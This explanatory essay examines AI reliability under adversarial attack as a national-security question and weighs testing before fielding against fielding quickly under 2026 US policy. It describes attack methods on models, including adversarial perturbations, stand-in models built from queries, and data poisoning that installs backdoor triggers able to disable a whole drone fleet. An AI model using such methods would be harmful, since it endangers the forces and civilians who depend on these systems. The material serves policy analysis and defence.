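# AI Reliability Under Attack as a National-Security Question, and the Risks of Fielding Untested Systems

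## What reliability means when someone is trying to make a system fail

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn most of their behaviour from data, and engineers usually judge them by how often they give the right answer on examples kept out of the training set. Armed forces use such systems to pick out targets in drone footage, electricity companies to forecast demand, and banks to spot fraud. In each case, somebody may want the system to fail and can often choose its inputs. Governments therefore have to decide how much evidence to require before they depend on these systems. Some people want to test thoroughly before fielding anything. Others want to field quickly and learn from use, and others want to keep general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and agents, out of high-stakes roles altogether. All three groups appeal to reliability, but they do not always mean the same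 thing by it.

### The official terms

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026), a directive on AI in the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other national-security bodies, sets out the US government's definitions of four terms. *Reliability* is a system's ability to "perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". *Robustness* is its ability to maintain a level of performance as circumstances vary, including in circumstances its designers never intended. *Steerability* is the ability to shape the system's internal behaviour so that it pursues chosen objectives, and *controllability* is the ability to monitor and correct what the system does.

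A drone that recognises armoured vehicles is reliable if it finds them at the altitude and in the weather its specification lists, and robust if it still finds them through smoke or under unfamiliar camouflage. It is steerable if its developers can get it to look for air-defence vehicles and ignore ambulances. It is controllable if an operator can see what it has picked out and call it off in time.

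Whoever writes the conditions in "under given conditions" decides whether they include an enemy. If they don't, a supplier can honestly call a system reliable after tests in which nobody interfered with it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, an operating envelope (the users, inputs and tools for which the claim holds) and documented evidence. The paper's envelope includes adversarial conditions, in which an opponent deliberately picks inputs, data or surroundings to cause failure.

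Accuracy captures much less than reliability does. Two AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves with software tools, can each succeed half the time but differ in how predictably they fail. One might always succeed on the same half of its tasks and always fail on the rest, while the other has a 50% chance of succeeding on every task. A commander can work around the first agent's failures because they always occur on the same tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference with a consistency score. It calculates (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the success rate over repeated runs, and averages the results over all tasks. The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0.

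Reliability under attack is also distinct from ordinary cybersecurity. The White House defines "AI security" separately, as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems, which roughly means keeping outsiders from reading, altering or disabling them. Many attacks on AI require no such access. Someone who paints a lorry so that a camera mistakes it for a bus has not broken into anything, and there is no faulty line of code to patch, because the error comes from what the model learned. (The boundary blurs with data poisoning, where an attacker plants material in the training data.) In *AI Security*, an excerpt from their 2023 book, Siva Kumar and Anderson asked the computer scientist David Evans what odds of a successful attack security engineers would tolerate in an operating system. The answer was less than 1 in 400 million. They put the attacker's success rate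 against AI models with the best defences of the day at roughly half of all attempts.

### Average error and worst-case error

Ordinary testing estimates an average. Write f for the system, x for an input, y for the right answer, and L for a loss that is 1 when the system is wrong and 0 when it is right. Testers draw examples from some distribution D, such as last year's drone footage, and estimate

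average error = E[ L(f(x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from D.

An opponent does not draw from D. The opponent looks through a set S of possible changes, everything within reach of the available paint, decoys or edited text, for the change δ that does the most harm:

worst-case error = E[ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ), y) ].

If S includes the option of doing nothing, the worst-case error is at least as high as the average error, and it can be far higher. An opponent who picks the time and place of the encounter also chooses x, so the worst-case error is no longer averaged over x.

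Running more ordinary tests does not close the gap. If a system completes a thousand random trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its average failure rate is below about 0.3%, but this puts no limit on the worst case. At a 2019 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019), Nicolas Papernot of Google Brain said that a model should work on inputs from the same distribution as its training data, but that a large part of the possible inputs probably lies outside anything it has modelled.

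The classic demonstration comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). One network in the study read handwritten digits and got 1.64% of its test images wrong. When the researchers added random noise of size 0.1 (on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1) to its training images, it made no errors. They then searched for the smallest changes that would fool it. Changes averaging 0.058, little more than half the size of the noise, caused errors on 100% of the images, so a test that used only random noise would have missed this weakness.

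*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation of why small changes to an input can mislead a model. In a simple case, a model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. An opponent can change each input by at most ε, and chooses the direction of each change to push the total the wrong way. The total then shifts by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. Each change is too small to notice, but the shift grows with the number of inputs, and a photograph has millions. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. For the digit images, which have 784 pixels, chosen changes can shift the total up to 28 times (the square root of 784) as far as random ones typically do.

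A simple classifier of this sort, which told 3s from 7s, misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of altered ones that a person could still read. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that deep networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness. Theorists are still studying the question; *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is a recent example.

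*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) plots the accuracy of two hypothetical classifiers as an attack gets stronger. The classifier that is more accurate without an attack deteriorates faster and ends up worse, so a procurement contest that scores only accuracy without an attack would choose the system that performs worse under a strong one.

### What repetition does to small probabilities

An opponent can also try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

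| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A defence that stops 99 attacks in 100 will probably have failed by the hundredth attempt, and almost certainly by the three hundredth. To hold the attacker's overall chance of success to 1% across 300 attempts, the defence can let through only about 1 attack in 30,000.

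Real attempts are rarely independent, which can help either the defender or the attacker. If a defence blocks a whole family of tricks, the three hundredth variation does no better than the first. But attackers also learn. Biggio and Roli describe how someone with no inside knowledge can send queries to a system, use the answers to train a stand-in model, and rehearse against it before attacking the real target. Attackers can also make more attempts when each one is nearly free, as with spam email, than when each is expensive, as with a decoy convoy. If operators notice the probing and cut it off, the number of attempts, n, stays small, which is a good practical reason to care about controllability.

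### Inconsistency without an attacker

Even when nobody is trying to fool them, leading models don't answer easy questions correctly every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) presents a test of 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The Google team grouped the questions into families of four close variants and ran 18 models on them several times. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated runs and across the variants, the average for those five fell to 85.8%.

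The same five models reached 100% when allowed four tries, so they could do the tasks but not reliably. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped far less with perception than with text. This matters for any plan to have a general-purpose model read aerial photographs.

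Kelly and colleagues built the families from seed questions that at least one of five models had already gotten wrong, so these percentages are not failure rates for everyday use. An opponent, though, would do more or less the same thing, looking for tasks that seem easy but that a model gets wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues found the same unevenness in agents. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times each on web-research tasks and simulated airline customer service. Accuracy rose considerably over those two years, but overall reliability rose only a little. Agents handled broken tools well and reworded instructions poorly, nearly the opposite of what one would expect from conventional software. The researchers deliberately excluded attacks, so their results describe only how agents perform when nobody is trying to make them fail.

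### Narrow systems, general-purpose models and agents

A narrow system does one job, such as labelling targets in images or forecasting a grid's load curve from weather and past demand. Engineers can specify the conditions it should operate in and, with effort, test most of them, but they can still make mistakes. Siva Kumar and Anderson recount how the US Air Force trained an experimental system to detect surface-to-surface missiles. It appeared to be 90% accurate, but its accuracy in field testing was about 25%. The training data had shown missiles only at an oblique angle, and the system could not cope with vertical ones. It failed without any enemy interference, and the Air Force never deployed it. Narrowness does not protect a system against an enemy either, since the digit classifiers that researchers fooled so completely were about as narrow as a system can be.

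A general-purpose model accepts almost any text or image, so nobody can list its inputs, and the distribution D in the formula for average error becomes a guess about what users will ask. An agent adds tools, memory and permission to act, and much of what it reads comes from strangers. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an out-of-date procedure, which the language model presents as current. The technician follows it and the repair is wrong, though no component has failed by itself. Commercial models change often, and Pan and colleagues also point out that after a change to the model, the prompt, a tool or the document store, old test results may no longer apply to the parts affected.

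How much unreliability is tolerable depends on whether a person checks the output. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures can be useful as an assistant, because a person reviews its work, but unacceptable when it acts on its own.

### Kinds of testing

The US government uses the term TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation) for checking a system before and during use. *Verification* means checking whether the system meets its written specification. *Validation* means checking whether it does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. The missile detector could have met a specification based on its own training images and still failed validation. *Developmental testing* takes place while engineers are building the system, mostly against technical requirements, to find faults early. In *operational testing*,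 typical users operate the system in realistic conditions, including against a simulated enemy. Of the four, operational testing comes closest to measuring worst-case error, and how close depends on how hard the simulated enemy tries to make the system fail.

### How the subject reached governments

Attackers were fooling machine learning systems well before deep learning made the problem famous. Biggio and Roli date the research field to 2004, when computer scientists showed that a few chosen changes to a spam email would get it past a filter and leave it readable. Spammers were already misspelling suspicious words and padding their messages with innocent ones, and in 2005 they began to put the text inside images. The results of 2013 and 2014 drew much wider attention because they showed the same weakness in the deep networks that companies and armed forces were starting to adopt.

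The Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy promised investment in systems that are "resilient, robust, reliable, and secure". *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Shipp, Clouse and colleagues, 2020) quotes that promise in describing a new working group on adversarial AI, which brought together the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. Congress also set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Its final report, in March 2021, warned that "the threat is not hypothetical" and that attacks on commercial machine-learning systems were already happening.

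The commission's standard was "justified confidence". Jane Pinelis, who led AI testing at the Pentagon, preferred that phrase to "trustworthiness" because one can try to measure confidence. *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, a chapter of NSCAI's final report, argues that if AI systems routinely fail to work as designed, leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them and Congress will not pay for them. It adds that reaching acceptable performance often involves deciding to accept some risk. Advocates of both testing and speed can find support in this reasoning.

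The official wording has since changed. The full title of the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum ends with "the Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence", according to *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. NSPM-11 replaced that memorandum and requires AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The White House gave the agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for the testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) of national-security AI. NSPM-11 itself sets no maximum failure rate.

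## The case for testing before fielding

People who want to test AI systems before fielding them often argue that an unvalidated system gives the opponent a weakness to exploit, because the opponent may come to know the system's faults better than its owner does. Lohn's *Hacking AI* (2020), a primer for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), contains much of the technical argument. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) gave the US government similar warnings in 2021.

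The argument for testing before fielding depends on four claims, all of which must be true. First, the system has flaws that its owner has not found. Second, an opponent can look for them in peacetime, often on a copy of the model. Third, the opponent can keep a flaw secret until a crisis. Fourth, because every unit runs the same model, one flaw can then disable all of them. If each claim had a 70% chance of being true, independently of the others, there would be about a 24% chance that all four were true, which is still a high risk for a weapon that a country relies on.

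### Flaws the owner has not found

Lohn shows how little work it takes to find a flaw. A common image classifier labelled a photograph of Georgetown's Healy Hall as a castle with 85.8% confidence. After Lohn's program made changes that people would find hard to notice, the classifier labelled it a triceratops with 99.9% confidence. The attack took at most 20 lines of code and ran in about a second. Lohn argues that every machine-learning model has weaknesses, which vary by type of model. Models with only a few inputs are harder to fool than image models, but models trained on few examples can reveal more about their training data.

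Owners cannot find all these flaws by checking a sample of a system's decisions. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), another CSET paper, points out that engineers could test many older automated systems exhaustively or analyse them mathematically. A modern AI system has too many possible inputs for that, so companies often check only a small sample, which cannot show how badly the system could fail on other inputs.

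Owners can also be overconfident about their systems' security. Schneier on Security's *Vulnerabilities in Weapons Systems* quotes a 2018 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. According to the report, operational tests routinely found mission-critical cyber vulnerabilities in weapons under development, yet program officials believed their systems were secure and discounted some of the results as unrealistic. Those flaws were in ordinary software, which testers have decades of experience with. NSCAI's *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, a chapter of its final report, cites a survey in which only three of 28 organisations had the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems.

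Weapons without AI have vulnerabilities too. Jammers blind radar, and flares draw off heat-seeking missiles. Lohn accepts this and does not want to ban machine learning from the armed forces, but flaws in AI are harder to repair. He compares them to flaws in computer hardware, which engineers can rarely fix with a quick software patch. Retraining a model costs more than finding a new attack on it, and defences tend to be narrow. A defence that holds against an attacker who limits the average change to each pixel may fail against one who limits the largest change.

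An air force that knows about a countermeasure can plan around it even if it cannot fix the underlying flaw. The danger therefore comes less from the flaw than from not knowing about it, and this part of the argument is well established.

### Searching in peacetime

Lohn had an exact copy of the model that mistook Healy Hall for a dinosaur. An opponent who recovered a crashed spy drone would also have a copy of its model, and could use it to design camouflage against other drones of that type. Arnold and Toner imagine insurgents who steal a targeting system's code from a contractor's server. In their scenario, the insurgents paint the roofs of their own vehicles so that the system labels the vehicles harmless, and paint parked school buses so that it labels the buses hostile, leading Air Force analysts to order strikes on the buses.

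An opponent without a copy of the deployed system can still attack it. Lohn expects the doctored picture of Healy Hall would fool many other classifiers too, although it would be harder to make them all see a triceratops. An opponent can also build a stand-in for the system by querying it, as Biggio and Roli describe, and Lohn notes that a few hundred or a few thousand queries can be enough.

Armed forces make it easier for opponents to search for weaknesses when they adopt commercial models. In *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026), the commentator Michael Aaron Cody notes that the Pentagon's chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, reached more than 1.7 million users within nine months and now offers versions of ChatGPT and Grok. Cody worries mainly about careless users and leaked data, but an opponent without access to GenAI.mil can also practise attacks on the public versions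 of the same companies' models. How well those attacks transfer depends on how much the military versions differ from the public ones.

The most serious objection is that an opponent may never find a flaw that works in the field. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a study that Lohn co-wrote for the research organisation RAND, examined attacks meant to hide objects from military AI and found that many were infeasible. The attacker would have to know too much about the model, and often had no practical way to get the altered input in front of it. Ordinary ways of hiding things could be cheaper and often worked better. The researchers concluded that such attacks pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic work implies.

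This finding should lower estimates of how often doctored images will decide a battle. But it covers only one kind of attack, and it depends partly on the opponent knowing little about the model. Zhang and colleagues advised the Pentagon to find out how much an attacker would gain from leaked knowledge of its models. Attackers can already get some of that knowledge from any model that the public can query or download.

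*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) says that attacks from academic papers may fail in real operations, and that ordinary cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical for an opponent who already has access to the network. Testers who examine only the model would miss these cyberattacks.

Searching for flaws also seems to be getting easier. The US military's cyber defence chief said in September 2026 that AI had caused a "tenfold" rise in vulnerabilities across the Pentagon's networks, according to Raw Story's *Top cyber general warns of Pentagon 'peril' as tech vulnerability spikes* (2026). That claim was about ageing conventional systems, and we can only guess how far it applies to flaws inside AI models. An opponent can certainly search in peacetime, but it is much less certain how often they would find a usable flaw.

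### Keeping a flaw for a crisis

An opponent who uses a flaw also reveals it, and so has reason to save a useful one for an important moment. Intelligence agencies already do this with flaws in ordinary software. The Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* describes how an attacker could poison a system's training data to install a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the system fail "at a time and place of their choosing". Alice Saltini, writing for the European Leadership Network, expects adversaries to look for weaknesses in military AI "especially in pre-conflict scenarios".

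Using a system in peacetime is a poor way to find flaws that an opponent is holding in reserve. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an opponent has such a flaw. After 500 successful missions the chance is still 1%, because a patient opponent would have let all 500 succeed. By contrast, an ordinary fault that ruins one mission in a hundred has less than a 1% chance of staying hidden that long. A good peacetime record is therefore strong evidence against ordinary faults but almost no evidence against a flaw held in reserve.

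Stockpiling remains an inference, however. Saltini says that adversaries are probably already working on such exploits but gives no documented case. A stockpiled flaw may also stop working if the owner retrains the model, and the opponent cannot check without risking discovery.

The danger is probably greatest for systems that are rarely updated. Arnold and Toner warn that machine-learning models from 2020 could still be in use decades later, just as banks and government agencies still run programs in COBOL, a language from 1960. An adversary has more reason to stockpile flaws in a target recogniser that stays unchanged in a missile for ten years than in a chatbot that its maker replaces every few months. Even an update might not remove a backdoor if the developer reuses the poisoned data.

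### When every unit shares the flaw

Arnold and Toner list "systems with many instances" among the conditions that make severe AI accidents more likely. If every car in a self-driving fleet uses the same image recognition algorithm, a flaw in that algorithm could make any of them crash. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes the same danger for weapons that choose their own targets. In the worst case, large numbers of them would attack friendly forces at once. This is called common-mode failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a flaw.

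Two hypothetical fleets have a thousand drones each. In the first, each drone has an independent 1% chance of failing. In the second, there is a 1% chance that all the drones share a flaw an opponent can exploit, and otherwise none fails.

| | Independent faults | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given drone fails | 1% | 1% |
| Average number lost | 10 | 10 |
| Usual outcome | 4 to 17 lost (about 97% of the time) | None lost (99% of the time) |
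| Chance of losing more than 30 | Less than 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 |
| Chance of losing all 1,000 | Practically zero | 1 in 100 |

The fleets differ only in how closely one drone's failure goes along with another's. If there are n drones, each fails with probability p, and the correlation between any two failures is ρ, then

variance of the number lost = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ].

The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 3 drones when ρ = 0, as in the first fleet, and about 100 when ρ = 1, as in the second. Even a small correlation has a large effect in a large fleet, since ρ = 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 3 to 10.

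A commander can compensate for independent faults by sending a few dozen extra drones, but that doesn't help with a shared flaw if the extra drones run the same model. In trials without an opponent, a fleet with a shared flaw would look better than one with independent faults, because it would lose no drones.

Identical copies of a model have identical flaws almost by definition, but an opponent may not be able to use one flaw against every copy at once. Losing all thousand drones is therefore an upper limit. A painted pattern fools only the drones that see it, whereas a trigger hidden in a signal they all receive could reach the whole fleet. The owner may also react after the first losses. Scharre argues that the damage a failing system can do depends on how dangerous its task is and how long it runs before a person can correct it. A fleet that pauses for human approval before each strike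 could stop after losing a few engagements, while one that acts alone could continue until it ran out of ammunition.

Owners can also spread the risk across models. If half the drones ran a second model with its own independent 1% chance of a flaw, the average loss would still be ten. The chance of losing everything would fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, in exchange for about a 2% chance of losing half. This helps only if the models' flaws are independent, and Lohn's doctored photograph suggests that different models often share some. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI vendors on its highest-classification networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry complain that the Pentagon has not increased its capacity to evaluate models to keep up.

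A fair comparison must also count human mistakes. Scharre argues that people are hard to hack. A soldier who hears an order over the radio to attack friendly forces may well suspect an enemy trick, but a machine cannot step outside its instructions in that way. People can still suffer common-mode failures, though. The Belfer Center paper describes how the Allies lined up inflatable tanks in England in 1944, and German reconnaissance as a whole mistook them for an army preparing to land at Calais. But that deception required balloons that looked like tanks, whereas a few stray marks may be enough to fool a model. NSCAI added that scientists know less about when and why AI fails than about the limits of other intelligent systems, including people.

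### Trust and adoption

Advocates of testing also say that it speeds up adoption. NSCAI warned that operators will not use systems that routinely fail, which implies that a rushed system may go unused. Kane and Chaudhry make the same argument about the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which required the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release. They think that shortening evaluation to meet the deadline defeats its purpose, because operators learn to distrust a model if nobody has mapped how it fails, and they bypass distrusted tools in the field. Kane and Chaudhry do not oppose adoption, and they call the removal of older bureaucratic barriers long overdue.

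They also warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Too much trust can later turn into too little. Operators defer to a system that sounds confident until it fails badly, and then stop using it even for tasks it does well. This is why NSCAI wanted testers to measure how people and machines perform together. If a test shows where a system fails, its users can rely on it elsewhere.

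The Belfer Center paper describes attacks meant only to make operators lose faith in a system. For example, an intruder might make a security camera's software raise the alarm at stray cats and swaying trees until the guards switch it off, and then walk in. This would be easier if the system already gave many false alarms.

A National Academies study of AI testing in the US Air Force likewise treats justified confidence as important to winning over users. These arguments are plausible and fit long experience with other automated equipment, but they rest on judgement. Settling the question would require comparing how much operators use the same tool with and without thorough testing beforehand. Operators can also learn a tool's limits by using it, although doing so in combat is more dangerous.

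### Misfires that start or widen a conflict

A system that wrongly detects an attack could do more damage than one that stops working. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Scharre recounts how Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense and reported a malfunction. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for launches. Nobody knows what Soviet leaders would have done if Petrov had reported the attack as real.

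In Arnold and Toner's fictional version, no one intervenes as Petrov did. An American missile defence system misidentifies glare over the Bering Strait as a series of launches and automatically fires interceptors. Chinese radar detects the interceptors, and Chinese commanders, believing they are under attack, order a retaliatory strike. Saltini describes a less direct route, in which an opponent corrupts AI-enabled intelligence systems that feed into nuclear command and control, creating a false impression of an imminent threat.

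Speed makes such errors harder to stop. Scharre compares the risk to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped push the Dow Jones share index down nearly 10% within minutes. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast, but countries at war have no equivalent authority to pause the fighting. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre raised the possibility of a "flash war", in which automated systems react to each other too fast for people to control the escalation.

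The 1983 alarm is good evidence that automated warning systems fail in conditions their designers overlooked, and a longer trial might well have exposed the problem with the clouds. Applying the case to deliberate attacks requires inference. An opponent would seldom want to convince a nuclear power that it was under attack, so accidents and interference by third parties seem more likely causes of a false alarm than a deliberate trick. Petrov's example supports keeping a person in the decision at least as strongly as it supports testing.

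### What the advocates would require

Testing reduces the risk of failure but cannot eliminate it, as Scharre says. Lohn therefore advises designers to assume that attackers will compromise some part of the system, and to build the rest so that it can cope. For example, a car whose camera misreads a stop sign with a sticker on it as a 45 mph speed limit can still stop safely if its lasers detect crossing traffic or its map shows a junction. Zhang and colleagues similarly recommend that military systems combine data from different kinds of sensors. Testers then have to find out how often the model fails and whether the whole system survives when it does.

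The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, an opinion piece by a former chief AI officer of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, calls for statistical tests of AI models against the conditions of each mission. The Pentagon would then approve a model for particular uses instead of declaring it safe for government in general. The former official argues that safety and performance do not conflict, because an accurate and reliable system is also the safest one. The former official sees no need for a new philosophy and wants the Pentagon to hold frontier models to the standard in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, which already requires rigorous verification and validation and realistic operational testing.

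NSCAI wanted testing to continue after fielding and called for dedicated red teams, which attack a system on its owner's behalf. The Belfer Center paper proposed requiring companies to meet security standards before they could sell AI to the government. Arnold and Toner called for a national testbed and a shared record of accidents and near misses.

All of this takes staff and money. Kane and Chaudhry object that NSPM-11 made assurance one of its four pillars without naming an office to run it or directing funds to it. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the Pentagon office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026.

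The amount of testing a system needs depends on how much its users will rely on the result. NSCAI borrowed its term "justified confidence" from an international engineering standard, which calls for stronger grounds for confidence in a system when people depend on it more. By that rule, software that drafts a supply request needs far less evidence than software that picks targets. The commission set no threshold for either and let the people who use each system decide how much confidence is enough.

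## The case for fielding quickly

People who want to field AI quickly usually accept that it will sometimes fail, but they argue that waiting also causes harm that nobody records. If an ambush kills soldiers whom a better drone would have warned, the casualty figures will not show that the drone was still in testing.

This view became US policy in 2026, but the push for speed is older. Under President Biden, the Pentagon set up a programme called Replicator to field drones within two years, by August 2025. According to a Brookings transcript (2025), the Pentagon wanted the drones to be numerous, autonomous and cheap enough to lose.

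### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, sent the Pentagon's leaders a six-page strategy for becoming an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth described military AI as a race for the foreseeable future and concluded that "speed wins". He told leaders that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend, and he did not estimate either risk.

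He ordered the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with suppliers for troops to get the latest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for future model purchases. He reasoned that models were becoming "smarter and more robust every day", so troops should not have to work with ones that were months or years old. His claim is only partly true of reliability, since Rabanser and colleagues found that agents became much more accurate over two years but only a little more reliable.

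Hegseth also listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with obstacles in data sharing, contracting, hiring and authorisations to operate (formal permissions to run software on military networks). He wanted officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". A new Barrier Removal Board would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute. It could not cancel a test required by law, but much of the Pentagon's review process is its own policy, including Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons.

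Hegseth wanted more of the testing to happen while systems were in use, with operators giving feedback within days and developers "pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt". One of his seven "pace-setting projects", Swarm Forge, would have combat units and technology companies work together to try out new ways of fighting, and another would improve simulations.

Hegseth asked for monthly figures on how fast the projects deploy AI, and for measures of how much people use it and how it affects missions. The public text contains no measure of how often systems fail or how well they resist attack. This choice of measures will probably shape what happens in practice, because officials who must report on speed every month but never on failures have an obvious reason to favour speed.

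### The presidential memorandum

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026, extending the push for speed to the intelligence agencies and other national-security bodies. The White House organised it around four pillars:

- **Adoption.** Agencies should remove unnecessary barriers and give their staff the most advanced models "without delay".
- **Adaptation.** They should adapt commercial and open-source AI from many suppliers, and build their own where commercial products are unsuitable.
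- **Assurance.** AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test it rigorously. They must also ensure that no company or adversary can disable it or, without the government's approval, materially change it.
- **Accountability.** Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for lawful use. Agencies may not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance.

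NSPM-11 gives agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing procedures so they can bring in new models rapidly. Kane and Chaudhry write that it requires agencies to deploy new models within a month, but that 30-day deadline comes from Hegseth's strategy and does not appear in the memorandum.

Trump also rescinded NSM-25, Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the new memorandum says NSM-25 burdened adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces dependent on single vendors. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift in which the government dropped several layers of pre-deployment review but kept the language on human accountability.

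*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* presents separate assessments for the Council on Foreign Relations by two former officials who see less of a break. Michael Horowitz, who used to run the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, finds more continuity than change but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out the policy. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, reads the memorandum as requiring both speed and safeguards. Biden's government relied on a civilian standards body for voluntary tests of frontier models, while Trump's brings testing in-house and makes assurance a condition of the contract.

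NSPM-11 is more favourable to testing than Hegseth's strategy, and an official could cite either. Small Wars Journal observes that the memorandum treats speed and safety as "parallel processes rather than sequential gates". That could work, provided testers can still get a system changed or withdrawn after it is in use. It also requires enough testers, and in 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of DOT&E, its independent office for operational testing.

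### What waiting costs

AI companies release new models so often that one may be out of date before the Pentagon finishes checking it. The wait can still be long under the new policy. ChatGPT arrived on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform, on 31 August 2026 "after months of security testing" (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). It was released there only for unclassified work.

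The harm from waiting depends on the job. A clerk without a chatbot spends longer on a report, but a ship without software to sort out incoming drones may lose sailors. Advocates also argue that delay weakens deterrence, because a rival that sees outdated forces may be more willing to start a war. The Pentagon's top AI officer responded to calls for a slowdown in AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

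Advocates can also say that new systems should be compared with the methods armed forces use now, which fail too. Tired analysts misidentify vehicles. Suppose they get 5% wrong and a new model gets 3% wrong. If they examine 10,000 vehicles a month, each month of waiting means 200 extra mistakes.

An opponent who attacks the model can reverse that advantage. Suppose the model is wrong about 50% of the vehicles disguised to fool it, while the analysts are still wrong about only 5%. The model then makes fewer mistakes overall only if less than about 4% of the vehicles are disguised. If the analysts get 20% of the disguised vehicles wrong, the limit rises to about 6%. These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters how practical such attacks are. Zhang and colleagues conclude that many of them would be infeasible in the field, which helps the case for fielding quickly.

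The case for fielding AI quickly is strongest for office work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has compared everyday use of AI to using a web browser, for which staff already have rules. DefenseScoop (2026) also quoted him as saying that target lists are still developed "independent of AI". That is hard to reconcile with Kane and Chaudhry's account of the 2026 campaign against Iran, in which US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Michael's account implies that most users can do little harm with a faulty model, but some could do a great deal if Kane and Chaudhry are right.

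### What Ukraine shows about learning in use

The drone war in Ukraine is a good example of armed forces learning from use. Both sides attack vehicles and trenches with small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which pilots steer using an onboard camera. Jammers can cut the radio link between the pilot and the drone. Engineers responded by changing frequencies, running fibre-optic cable from the drone to the pilot, and adding software that can steer the drone over the last part of its flight if the link fails. Each side then looked for ways to defeat the other's changes.

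Laboratory testing would struggle to keep up with drone warfare, because the enemy keeps changing the conditions in which soldiers use the drones. If a test takes nine months and the enemy brings in new jammers after three, the results will be out of date when the test ends. At the front, a real opponent is trying to defeat the drone every day, so use in combat does much of what operational testing is supposed to do.

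The war also suits this way of learning. A pilot usually knows within minutes whether a drone has hit, missed or lost its signal. Each drone is cheap, and one failure seldom decides a battle. Above all, the enemy is already fighting and has little reason to save a good countermeasure for later, because a working jammer protects its soldiers now.

It is harder to say how much of the drones' success comes from fast updating. To find out, one would want to compare the same drone's hit rates against the same jamming before and after each update. A rise in the overall hit rate could have other causes, such as pilots gaining experience or the enemy's defences changing. Many of the improvements were also to radios and cables, not AI. The example is good evidence for rapid engineering during combat, but much weaker evidence for giving a general-purpose model a military job before testing it.

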